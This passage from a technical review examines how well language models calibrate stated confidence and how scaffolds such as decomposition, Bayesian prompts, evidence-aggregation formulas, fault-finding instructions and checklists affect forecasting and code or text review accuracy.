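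Finlay and colleagues' models, which were rewarded only for right answers, had AUROC at chance level, whereas the reinforcement-learning models that Zeng and colleagues tested were good at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones on mathematics. The difference may be due to when the models were asked to state their confidence. Finlay and colleagues' models did so throughout training, but their reward did not depend on whether that confidence was accurate. Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence only after training, which, as far as is known, had never involved it.

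Average confidence before and after reasoning, for the model trained on both, shows what the reasoning contributed:

| Model and questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 79% → 84% | 63% → 55% |
| 30B, mathematics | 94% → 87% | 91% → 65% |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 90% → 80% | 89% → 53% |

Before reasoning, the 30B model was almost equally confident about questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong. After reasoning, it was more confident about the ones it got right, by 22 points on mathematics and 27 on TriviaQA. A uniform shift in confidence would not have widened this gap. The model's first estimates were also too high overall. If confidence is calibrated both before and after reasoning, individual estimates can rise or fall, but the average must stay the same, because it equals the model's accuracy both times. On mathematics, the model's average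 confidence fell from about 93% to 83%, and its accuracy was 82%, so only the second confidence was close to calibrated.

To test whether each confidence needs its own target, Finlay and colleagues trained versions with the targets swapped. Swapping made almost no difference to the 7B model's ECE on mathematics (0.024 swapped, 0.028 matched), but on other subjects the matched version had lower ECE, for example 0.082 against 0.128 on TriviaQA. AUROC changed little. The gains from matching were larger in the 30B model, but its matched and swapped versions also differed in how their training steps were divided, so the targets may not explain all of the improvement. The mathematics results are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

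Obscure facts remained difficult even with this training. On SimpleQA, the 30B model was right about 5% of the time, and its average confidence on wrong answers fell from 88% before reasoning to 44% afterwards. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, more reasoning on the same kind of question had made calibration worse, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on how developers trained the model to handle uncertainty. Even after reasoning, the 30B model's confidence was far above its accuracy, and it averaged only 9 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

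## Forecasting experiments with decomposition and other structured methods

Forecasting avoids two problems that affect question-answering experiments. A model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happens after its training data ends. The answer is also itself a probability, so a scaffold can improve the Brier score only through calibration or refinement.

The drawback is that each event has only one outcome, so researchers need many questions to tell a well-calibrated forecaster from a lucky one. For reference, stating 50% on every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. If 30% of the events happen, stating that base rate on every question gives 0.21, although a forecaster would have to know the rate in advance.

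### Superforecasters' methods as prompts

Superforecasters are people who consistently beat their peers in forecasting tournaments. Their habits include starting from the base rate of similar events, splitting an event into parts, and arguing both sides. Researchers have written these habits into prompts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), for example, prompts the model to base its first estimate on how often similar events have occurred.

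Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tested several forecasting strategies on PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. The model forecast 78 events from a prediction market for Google employees, with forecasts dated 1 August 2022. In the decomposition method, it listed the things that would have to happen first, judged each one, and used those judgments in its final forecast.

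A plain prompt scored 0.122, slightly better than the market's 0.133 (lower is better). Prompts that asked the model to argue both sides scored 0.155, those that started from base rates scored 0.156, and those that broke the question into parts scored 0.190. About a quarter of the events happened, so forecasting 26% every time would also have scored 0.19. On a second set of events, breaking the question into parts again did worst, scoring 0.182 against 0.106 for the plain prompt.

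Much of the decline in accuracy came from the model giving higher probabilities overall. The breakdown scored better than the plain prompt on events that happened (0.238 against 0.341, where lower is better) but much worse on those that didn't (0.173 against 0.050). Asking only for a rationale also raised the model's probabilities. The plain prompt benefited from a bias toward low probabilities. It gave events an average probability of 25% and their opposites 60%, for a total of about 86% rather than 100%.

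Pratt and colleagues conclude that the structured methods looked bad because they raised probabilities on a set where most events didn't happen, and that forecasting ability may not have suffered. To correct for this, they average the score on events that happened with the score on events that didn't, which leaves the breakdown at 0.205, closer to the plain prompt's 0.196. But this weighted score rewards overstating rare events. On these 78 events, a flat 50% would score better (0.25) than a flat, perfectly calibrated 26% (0.31). An overseer who needs calibrated probabilities should therefore use the ordinary score, on which the breakdown did badly.

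### Thirty-eight prompts on a hundred questions

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, ran a much broader test with a preregistered analysis. They compared 37 prompts with a control that only asked for a probability. They tested four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) on 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, on subjects ranging from elections to weather. The models were given only the question, and their average Brier scores, between 0.208 and 0.227, were not far below the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

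The table shows some of the prompts. The change in Brier score comes from the main analysis, which compares each forecast with the same model's control forecast on the same question. A positive change means a worse score.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Mean distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 points |
| Frequency ("Out of 100 similar cases...") | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 15.9 |
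| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Splitting the period up to the deadline | −0.008 | 16.2 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the last two differ significantly from the control, and both did harm. The Fermi prompt told the model to estimate the main components and combine them. The Bayesian prompt told it to start with a prior probability and update it for "each new piece of information". The propose-evaluate-select prompt asked for five candidate answers, an assessment of each, and a choice of the most promising. (The paper's table seems to apply its correction for multiple comparisons twice, but applying it once leads to the same verdicts.)

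The two base-rate prompts were significantly better than the control only in a simpler analysis that treated all the forecasts as independent. This analysis overstates the evidence, because four models answering the same 100 questions tend to be wrong on the same ones.

Nearly every prompt moved forecasts away from 50%. To see whether this helped, write a forecast as p = 0.5 + x, and let y be 1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. With o as the outcome (1 or 0), the squared error is

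$$(p-o)^2=\tfrac{1}{4}+x^2-xy$$

The x² term is the penalty for moving a forecast away from 50%, whatever the outcome. The xy term is positive when the move was towards the correct side, and it lowers the score. The average penalty, calculated from the paper's means and standard deviations, was 0.036 for the control and 0.063 for Bayesian reasoning. This rise of 0.027 accounts for nearly all of the worsening in the score. The Bayesian prompt made forecasts more extreme without moving them any further towards the correct side on average, and a recalibration slope below 1 could undo most of its effect.

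Step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts more extreme, which raised the penalty by 0.017. The score still improved, so the larger moves must have gone mostly in the right direction. Propose-evaluate-select raised the penalty by only 0.015 but worsened the score by 0.033, so its forecasts must have been on the wrong side more often, which recalibration can't fix.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the underlying reasoning. A more specific possibility is that the models counted the same evidence twice. A model without search has no new information to update on, so it can only list facts that may already have shaped its prior, and several of those facts may overlap. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar drift towards extremes, in which writing a rationale before choosing "Yes" or "No" often pushes the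 probabilities of those two words towards 0 or 1. However, the paper measures the model's internal word probabilities, not a probability the model states.

The effect of event decomposition was not statistically significant. However, the estimate and its test statistic imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.004 to +0.018, so any improvement from the prompt alone is probably too small to be useful.

### A prompt that superforecasters wrote

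In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some of the prompts combined the more promising short ones, and others came from automatic generators or earlier papers on forecasting. None improved the score significantly in the main analysis, and the reasoning models behaved much like the others.

One prompt significantly worsened forecasts, raising the Brier score by 0.023. Superforecasters had written it for the benchmark that supplied the questions. With this prompt, the model first gives odds for the event, then thinks of two or three related statements, gives new odds assuming each is true, and settles on overall odds.

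These steps leave out half of what the calculation needs. Under the rule for splitting a probability by a related event, the model also needs the probability that each statement is true and the probability of the outcome if the statement is false. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the chance of a factory closing from 20% to 70%. The overall chance of closure is 25%, but the prompt directs the model only to the 70%. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while the six models' averages across all prompts ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%. Such an upward shift would hurt accuracy if, as is usual, most of the events didn't happen. The evidence of harm is weaker than for the Bayesian prompt, because the effect was no longer statistically significant in the simpler analysis after correction for multiple comparisons.

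### Sub-questions with their own research

Bosse and colleagues got a better result from decomposition, using newer models with web access. They drew 500 questions at random from a larger set about the last months of 2025. Each question had three to five sub-questions, which GPT-5 researched and forecast without knowing the main question. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast, and was instructed to use the sub-forecasts if they helped but not to anchor on them too much.

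| Material for the final forecast | Brier score | Calibration term | Refinement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the main question | 0.141 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| The same, plus researched sub-questions | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

The whole gain was in calibration. The calibration term fell by 0.018, while refinement, where higher is better, fell by 0.008. With sub-questions, the probabilities matched observed frequencies more closely but distinguished slightly less well between events that happened and events that didn't.

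Recalibration might have improved the score as much as the sub-questions did, with less computation. Removing the baseline's entire calibration error would have brought its score to 0.115, well below the 0.132 achieved with sub-questions. No formula fitted on past forecasts would remove all of it, but removing about a third would have been enough to match the sub-questions. Every model's average forecast in the main evaluation was too high, between 37% and 42% when only 29% of events happened, and lowering all the probabilities would correct much of that error.

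The baseline's calibration may also have been worse on this sample by chance. On the full set of 1,499 questions, the same combination of models had a calibration term of 0.013, half its value on these 500. A scaffold that happened to shift forecasts in the right direction for this sample would seem more effective than it is.

The improvement is uncertain. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of samples. They call the improvement significant, but 94.4% falls just short of the usual 95% standard, even in a one-sided test.

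Two further factors could explain any real improvement. The sub-questions brought several extra rounds of research, and no condition in the experiment researched the main question as extensively. The extra research also took place on 23 October instead of 21 October. Two days is short compared with the ten weeks until the deadline, but news from those days could have settled a few questions or made their outcomes clearer.

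Bosse and colleagues' experiment differs from Schoenegger and colleagues' in several ways that could matter. Its sub-questions brought in new evidence, whereas the 2024 prompts only rearranged what the models already knew. Its models were also a generation newer. Its final forecaster received finished sub-forecasts from separate sessions, so it didn't have to break the question into parts, assess them and combine them in one reply. Later experiments vary some of these factors separately.

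### The same evidence, combined by formula

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, kept the evidence fixed and changed only how their system turned it into a forecast. In the baseline, a model reads everything the search found and states probabilities. In LEAP, one model call estimates a prior without any evidence, and separate calls each read a single item and label how strongly it supports or opposes each option. A program turns the labels into numbers and uses Bayes' rule to combine them with the prior, so the model never states a final probability.

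Combining evidence this way can easily count the same fact twice. In one of LEAP's settings, strong support multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. With a prior of 30%, one strongly supportive article raises the probability to 71%, and a second raises it to 93%. If both articles quote the same report, the second adds no new evidence and 93% is far too high. LEAP therefore groups items that share a source and keeps one from each group.

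The table gives results for GPT-5.4-mini on 60 tasks.

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of all the evidence | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same with LEAP's prior, average of two forecasts | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Averaging probabilities instead of using Bayes' rule | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |

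The method in the second row uses about as much text as LEAP and has the same prior, so neither the amount of text nor the prior explains all of LEAP's advantage. Removing the grouping nearly doubled ECE, which is consistent with the formula then counting repeated reports as separate evidence. Without a prior, the formula did worse than the single reading.

ECE is unreliable on so few tasks. Even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.1 on 60 tasks in five equal bins. In the larger comparison, with 347 tasks and five models, LEAP had a better Brier score for three models and a slightly worse one for two. Fewer than half of those tasks were forecasts. The rest were research questions with fixed answers, which the researchers had converted, mostly to multiple choice.

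A similar comparison in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* had the opposite result. Its agent keeps a written summary of the evidence for and against an event, together with a probability, and revises both as it searches. The paper replayed the agent's searches on 80 questions and replaced its revisions with Bayes' rule, using a model's ratings of how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. The Brier scores, converted from the paper's rescaled index, were 0.088 for the agent's own revisions, 0.117 for the best version of the formula and 0.136 for the starting probabilities. ECE was 0.083 for the agent and 0.103 for that version of the formula.

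This comparison favoured the formula, because the weight that scales every piece of evidence up or down was chosen to perform best on the same 80 questions. For the simplest ratings that weight was 0.05, so the formula did best when those ratings had almost no effect.

A formula can therefore beat a model's overall judgment or lose to it, depending on the quality of its inputs and on what it replaces. LEAP removed duplicate sources and replaced a single reading of a set of documents. In the other experiment, the formula replaced an agent that had been revising its view throughout and choosing each search based on that view. LEAP takes only labels from the model, and its designers set how far each label moves the odds, so part of its calibration comes from the designers.

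The running summary is also a scaffold, and its effect depended on the model. On 200 questions from prediction markets, adding it cut the Brier score of Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 0.045 to 0.025 and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 0.044 to 0.028, but GPT-5.4 did not improve. On questions about economic and other data series, it made little difference for any of the three models. With the summary, the two Gemini models' repeated forecasts of the same market question also varied much less. The prompts for the market questions included the market price, and restating a probability at every step may have kept the forecasts closer to that price.

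### A computed starting point

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, tested a scaffold on questions whose outcomes nobody yet knew, so the agent could not find the answers on later web pages. The agent first looks for a suitable statistical model. To estimate the probability that a share price will pass a threshold, for example, it usually assumes a standard distribution of price changes, looks up the share's volatility, and computes a base probability in code. It then lists circumstances that the statistical model leaves out, checks that they don't overlap, and assigns each a multiplier for the odds.

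On 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026, this scaffold improved GPT-5.4's forecasts compared with an ordinary search agent. The Brier score fell from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on those from its competitor Kalshi. Both scores were better than those of the market prices at the time of the forecast (0.149 and 0.106). On Polymarket, the gain was large for cryptocurrencies (0.160 to 0.126) and negligible for sports (0.254 to 0.252). The smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also improved overall on both markets.

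More searching doesn't explain these gains. In a separate test on 90 questions, the structured agent forecast better than the ordinary one at medium and high reasoning effort despite making substantially fewer searches. It also found different evidence, because the statistical model determined what it looked up. In a comparison on 37 events, the base probability scored 0.080 after about 12 searches when the statistical model was chosen before searching, compared with 0.088 after about 24 searches when searching came first.

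The formula for combining the parts contributed less. On the same 37 events, multiplying the odds scored 0.076 and having the model weigh the same factors in prose scored 0.082, a difference that could easily be chance. On 369 questions about whether a price or other value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the later adjustments improved the score only to 0.094.

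Cao and colleagues also had a second model compare the agent's factors on share-price questions with what later happened. About 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction, but the second model judged that the agent overstated a factor's importance much more often than it understated it. The second model knew the outcomes, which can make a reasonable estimate look like a mistake. Still, overstated updates would produce the same kind of extreme forecasts as the Bayesian prompt did in 2024.

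The age of the models can't fully explain the difference between the older and newer results. The kind of structure also matters, since GPT-5.4 gained from a computed base probability but not from a running summary. But none of these experiments repeats the 2024 prompts on a 2026 model, and a current model might handle a bare instruction to decompose a forecast better than GPT-4o did.

### Choosing the sub-questions

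Decomposition also depends on whether a model can pick sub-questions that matter. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a *crux* as a sub-question whose answer could change the conclusion and on which a model's repeated forecasts of the same event differ. They asked models to name the cruxes in advance and compared the lists with the disagreements that appeared. The forecasts covered 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

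The predicted cruxes were a poor match for the points on which the forecasts actually differed. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed on matters such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. Missing information can't explain the poor match for the basketball games, because the model read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts before it named the cruxes.

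Reber and colleagues report that the models did "worse than a random shuffle", meaning that the predicted and actual cruxes overlapped less than one would expect if both lists came from a single source. To get that baseline, they pool the predicted and actual cruxes, group those that mean the same, and reassign them to the two lists at random. The result shows that the lists differ systematically, but not that the models predict worse than by guessing. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since the example of a predicted crux concerns the coming game and the example of an actual one concerns a past result.

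A crux in this sense also describes the model's forecasts rather than the event. A sub-question can decide the outcome but never appear as a crux because every forecast is based on the same, possibly wrong, answer to it. Researching that sub-question could be the most useful function of a scaffold.

The number of cruxes is a more practical problem. Nine forecasts of a basketball game typically produced 28 distinct cruxes, and the count was still rising with each added forecast. On the Metaculus questions, it levelled off at about five. A scaffold that prompts for three to five sub-questions could therefore cover most of the disagreement on the Metaculus questions but only a small part of it on the basketball game, and an overseer can't easily tell from the model's own list which case applies.

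## Checklists and fault-finding instructions when models review work

When a model reviews finished work, a developer can write a checklist of sub-questions in advance so the model doesn't have to choose its own. Two looser scaffolds are having the model go over the reasoning behind an answer a second time and instructing it to find faults.

Calibration can be measured only when a reviewer states its confidence. Studies in which the reviewer only passes or fails the work instead report how much correct work it passes and how much flawed work it catches. A prompt that makes the reviewer reject more of both acts much like a uniform shift in confidence, because the reviewer becomes stricter but no better at telling good work from bad.

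### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. A separate session of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, it could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the work, it saw what the agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed code change) and either judged it directly or searched for bugs first.

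Each cell gives mean confidence, ECE and AUROC.

| Assessment | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% / 0.35 / 0.62 | 99% / 0.77 / 0.53 | 64% / 0.38 / 0.64 |
| After, plain review | 73% / 0.42 / 0.58 | 77% / 0.66 / 0.51 | 61% / 0.37 / 0.55 |
| After, fault-finding | 61% / 0.30 / 0.55 | 62% / 0.53 / 0.57 | 47% / 0.24 / 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident. Gemini gave its finished patches an average 77% chance of working, but only 22% worked. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Every assessment in the table scored worse than these baselines, including the best one, Claude's fault-finding review, at 0.26.

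All three models had a higher AUROC when they assessed the task before the work than in the plain review afterwards, although they had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, a model gave a browser task a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The differences in AUROC are only 0.02 to 0.09, and with 100 tasks the 95% interval around each value is about 0.25 wide, so the pattern could be due to chance.

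Confidence fell during the work. Claude's average went from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% and then 17%, which is below its actual success rate. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet" and judge it uninformative because average confidence on successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first two checkpoints. The checkpoint prompt included the short checklist described earlier in every condition, so the drop could come from the checklist questions or from seeing unfinished work.

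These mid-task estimates also contradict the paper's claim that fault-finding gave the best calibration of all the methods. GPT's ECE was 0.19 at the last checkpoint and Claude's was 0.19 at the middle one, both lower than with fault-finding. But the AUROCs at those points were 0.53 and 0.52, so an overseer who chose the assessment with the lowest ECE would have picked one that barely distinguished working patches from broken ones.

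Combining estimates leads to the same problem. When Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the work, ECE was 0.32 and AUROC was 0.57. Taking the higher estimate raised ECE to 0.44 but gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best in the study. Claude's results followed the same pattern.

### Why fault-finding reduced overconfidence

The fault-finding instruction cut ECE compared with plain review, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Across the models, the share of failed tasks given a confidence of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%.

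In one example, the fault-finding instruction led to a better estimate for a patch that failed. The patch, for a library catalogue, added a missing identifier to a list of fields, and the plain reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

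Kaddour and colleagues' test for a uniform shift shows whether such cases are typical.

| Model | Drop on working patches | Drop on failed patches | p-value for the difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT, the effect was a uniform shift. Platt scaling of the plain reviews gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the 0.30 from fault-finding, and needed no second review. The 0.01 is probably too good, because Platt scaling makes mean confidence equal the success rate on whatever tasks it is fitted to, and Kaddour and colleagues don't report testing the formula on other tasks. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate by about 4 points, but recalibration would still have a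 much lower ECE than fault-finding. However, because the AUROC is only 0.58, the new confidences would mostly lie near 35%, and an overseer would learn little from them about which patches to check.

For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes and AUROC rose, so if the figures are right, confidence did not fall uniformly. Neither difference is statistically significant, with only 22 and 27 successes, but Claude's result is more promising.

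Kaddour and colleagues also report that fault-finding reduced false consensus among the three models. Before the work, the models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, and their shared prediction was correct in 13% of those. With fault-finding, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct in 38% of those. However, most attempts failed, so any change that pushed estimates below 50%, even a uniform shift, would have made agreement more accurate.

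The instruction also raised the reviewers' average number of steps from 12.7 to 23.4 and more than doubled the cost. No condition had reviewers do the same amount of work without the instruction, so the gain for Claude and Gemini may come from the extra work rather than from looking for faults.

The effort setting alone can change a model's review. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches with the same prompt at low, medium and high effort. All the patches passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. In most rejections, the models named the real defect, and higher effort led to more rejections of this kind. Across all models and effort levels, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones.

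These are acceptance rates, not confidences, so they don't measure calibration. The labels are also open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the original problem description may not require what the failed test checks. Without those patches, the evidence no longer supported a benefit from effort.

### A second pass over the reasoning

Mei and colleagues ran the second pass described earlier, with the neutral prompt and the two fault-seeking prompts, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. They used three difficult question sets, which covered graduate-level science, questions that need several implicit steps, and obscure facts (SimpleQA).

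Neutral re-reading moved more answers into the 85% to 100% confidence range and slightly raised average expected calibration error (ECE). Models tend to report higher confidence in an answer after reading an argument for it with no hint that the argument is flawed. Both fault-seeking prompts lowered confidence and average ECE, with the largest improvements on SimpleQA.

The harshest prompt, which also hid the first confidence score, raised ECE slightly on the multi-step questions. A shift in confidence would produce this result. Almost any drop in confidence improves calibration on SimpleQA, where every model was right less than 40% of the time, but the same drop can leave confidence too low on questions that the models mostly get right. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC for the second pass, so it is unclear from their results whether confidence fell more on wrong answers.

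The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more confident and worse calibrated. The share of Claude's confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues suggest that undisclosed details of Claude's design may be responsible. Claude started out the best calibrated of the three, which could explain a small benefit but not a rise in confidence.

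Claude Opus 4.5 reacted to fault-finding in the opposite way in the coding experiment. It is newer than Claude 3.7 and could search the code for evidence, while Claude 3.7 could only read the earlier reasoning, and either difference might matter. A developer can't assume that a fault-finding prompt that lowers one model's confidence will lower another's.

### Stricter verdicts without better judgment

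The harm from fault-finding is clearer when the reviewer gives only a verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if short programs met their written requirements. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one. Under the simplest prompt, the models only had to answer yes or no. Under the fullest, a model that answered no also had to explain the problem and fix the code. The table gives the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

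| Model | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% → 73% | 2.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% → 36% | 2.4% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% → 34% | 8.5% → 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 84% | 17.1% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% → 49% | 6.7% → 4.9% |

Every model became stricter. GPT-4o, for example, stopped accepting four buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. But asking for an explanation without a fix made Mistral more lenient on the same tasks, and the full prompt led Llama to accept slightly more buggy programs on a small set of classic algorithms.

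The prompt asked for the yes-or-no answer first, and a model such as GPT-4o doesn't reason before it replies, so it gave its verdict before writing any explanation. The mention of explaining and fixing faults probably made "no" a more likely reply, since the explanation came too late to uncover new faults that could change the verdict. Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Almost half were claims of faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault, and 14% were requirements that the task had never stated.

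Warnings can have a similar effect. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models used a record to check whether documents were current, and missed faults where the record had gaps. After a warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the faults that the gaps had caused them to miss, but their false alarms rose back to about the level seen without any record. The models seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, without weighing the two case by case.

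Adding more fault-finders doesn't guarantee a better result. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to refute the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. One practical test exposed the mistake. This is a single case, but it shows why a reviewer that can run a test has an advantage over one that can only argue.

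Reviewers also tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed list of verdicts. On the items where Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may reflect the human judges' unwritten rating habits. Even so, an overseer can't treat agreement between two reviewers as two separate pieces of evidence.

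### Confidence computed from a checklist

The job site Indeed developed *VERDI* for models that check AI-written text about job applicants. The reviewing model extracts each factual claim from the text, looks for support in the applicant's résumé, and marks the claim as verified, fabricated or not found. If it marks any claim as fabricated, the verdict is "no". A program then computes a confidence in the verdict from the written analysis, instead of asking the model how confident it is.

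The program measures three main things:

- the share of reasoning steps that point the same way as the verdict
- the share of claims on the majority side, so that 9 verified claims out of 10 give 0.9
- the share of quotations in the analysis that really occur in the source, weighted by length

It also counts words, hedges, negations and quotations. A logistic regression (Platt scaling extended to several inputs) turns the seven numbers into a probability, using weights fitted to verdicts that people have already marked.

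The table shows results for GPT-4.1 mini on about 476 texts per criterion. The accuracy column compares one overall question with the sub-checks. The last two columns compare the model's stated confidence with the confidence the program computed.

| Criterion | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text make claims about the applicant? | 96.2% → 98.7% | 0.851 | 0.806 |
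| Are those claims accurate? | 80.5% → 88.1% | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Are the chosen skills relevant? | 79.2% → 89.2% | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Does the text overpromise? | 95.8% → 96.0% | 0.735 | 0.459 |

Sub-checks raised accuracy most on the two criteria that require comparing details with a source. The computed confidence was also much better than the stated confidence on those criteria, but it was worse than guessing on overpromising, where there are few separate claims to check.

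The sub-checks may account only for the accuracy. When the developers applied the same program to ordinary step-by-step explanations, AUROC was 0.754 on a set of news summaries, compared with 0.709 for the structured analysis, and 0.658 on a fact-checking set, compared with 0.722. Both differences are within the variation between test runs. On the Indeed texts, the four simple counts alone reached 0.843, slightly better than all seven measures together. The way a model writes seems to contain much of the information about errors, with or without a checklist, although the simple counts didn't work well on other kinds of text.

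The measure of agreement between steps and verdict can also give a correct verdict a low score. In one worked example, a text makes two verified claims and one fabricated one, so the correct verdict is "no". The paper gives an agreement of two thirds, but by its own definition only one step in three points to "no". Either way, the score is low because the evidence is mixed, even though the fabricated claim is enough to settle the verdict. Wrong verdicts also often get high scores. In 59% of the errors on the fact-checking set, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the wrong verdict.

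On logical plausibility, as on the criterion described earlier, stricter sub-checks lowered accuracy and reportedly raised AUROC. Accuracy fell from 100% to 91.4%, while the paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.16. That gain can't be right as stated, because AUROC is undefined at 100% accuracy, where there are no errors to rank.

*VERDI* again attributes this to outdated human labels, which a later review confirmed for 67 texts. But this explanation undermines the gain in AUROC. If the label is wrong and the reviewer is right, low confidence in the verdict is a mistake, yet an AUROC computed from the old label counts it as a success. The low confidence scores helped find labels that needed a second look, which is different from identifying wrong verdicts.

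### The content of a checklist sets its strictness

Most research on checklists measures only verdicts. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether strictness comes from the reviewing model or the checklist. They wrote 24 correct and 48 flawed security reports about invented computer networks and had Claude models grade them. A report passed only if the answer to every check was yes.

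Reviewing models passed 96% of correct reports when they used six handwritten checks, but only 4% when they used twelve checks that Claude Opus 5.5 had written from the same information. They caught every flawed report with either list. Switching between three reviewing models, or rewriting the checks as a paragraph, changed these figures by only a few points. Correct reports failed the generated checks because those checks required things outside the task, such as advice on how to fix each problem.

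When a report must pass every check, small faults in the checks add up. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, and the failures are independent, only about 60% of correct reports pass. The failures here were close to independent, since multiplying the pass rates of the separate checks predicted the overall rate to within 2 points. With another generated list, allowing one "no" raised the pass rate from 5.6% to 69.4%.

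Asgari and colleagues found the same effect on answers that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source.

| Review | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Three checks made the reviewer a little stricter, with a reasonable loss of correct passes. Adding the next seven lowered the share of faithful answers it passed by 36 points, largely because some of them forbade mild inferences that the human markers had accepted, and raised the share of unfaithful answers it caught by at most 4 points. When the reviewer read the same ten checks as a single paragraph, it passed 75% of faithful answers, since one doubtful item no longer decided the outcome.

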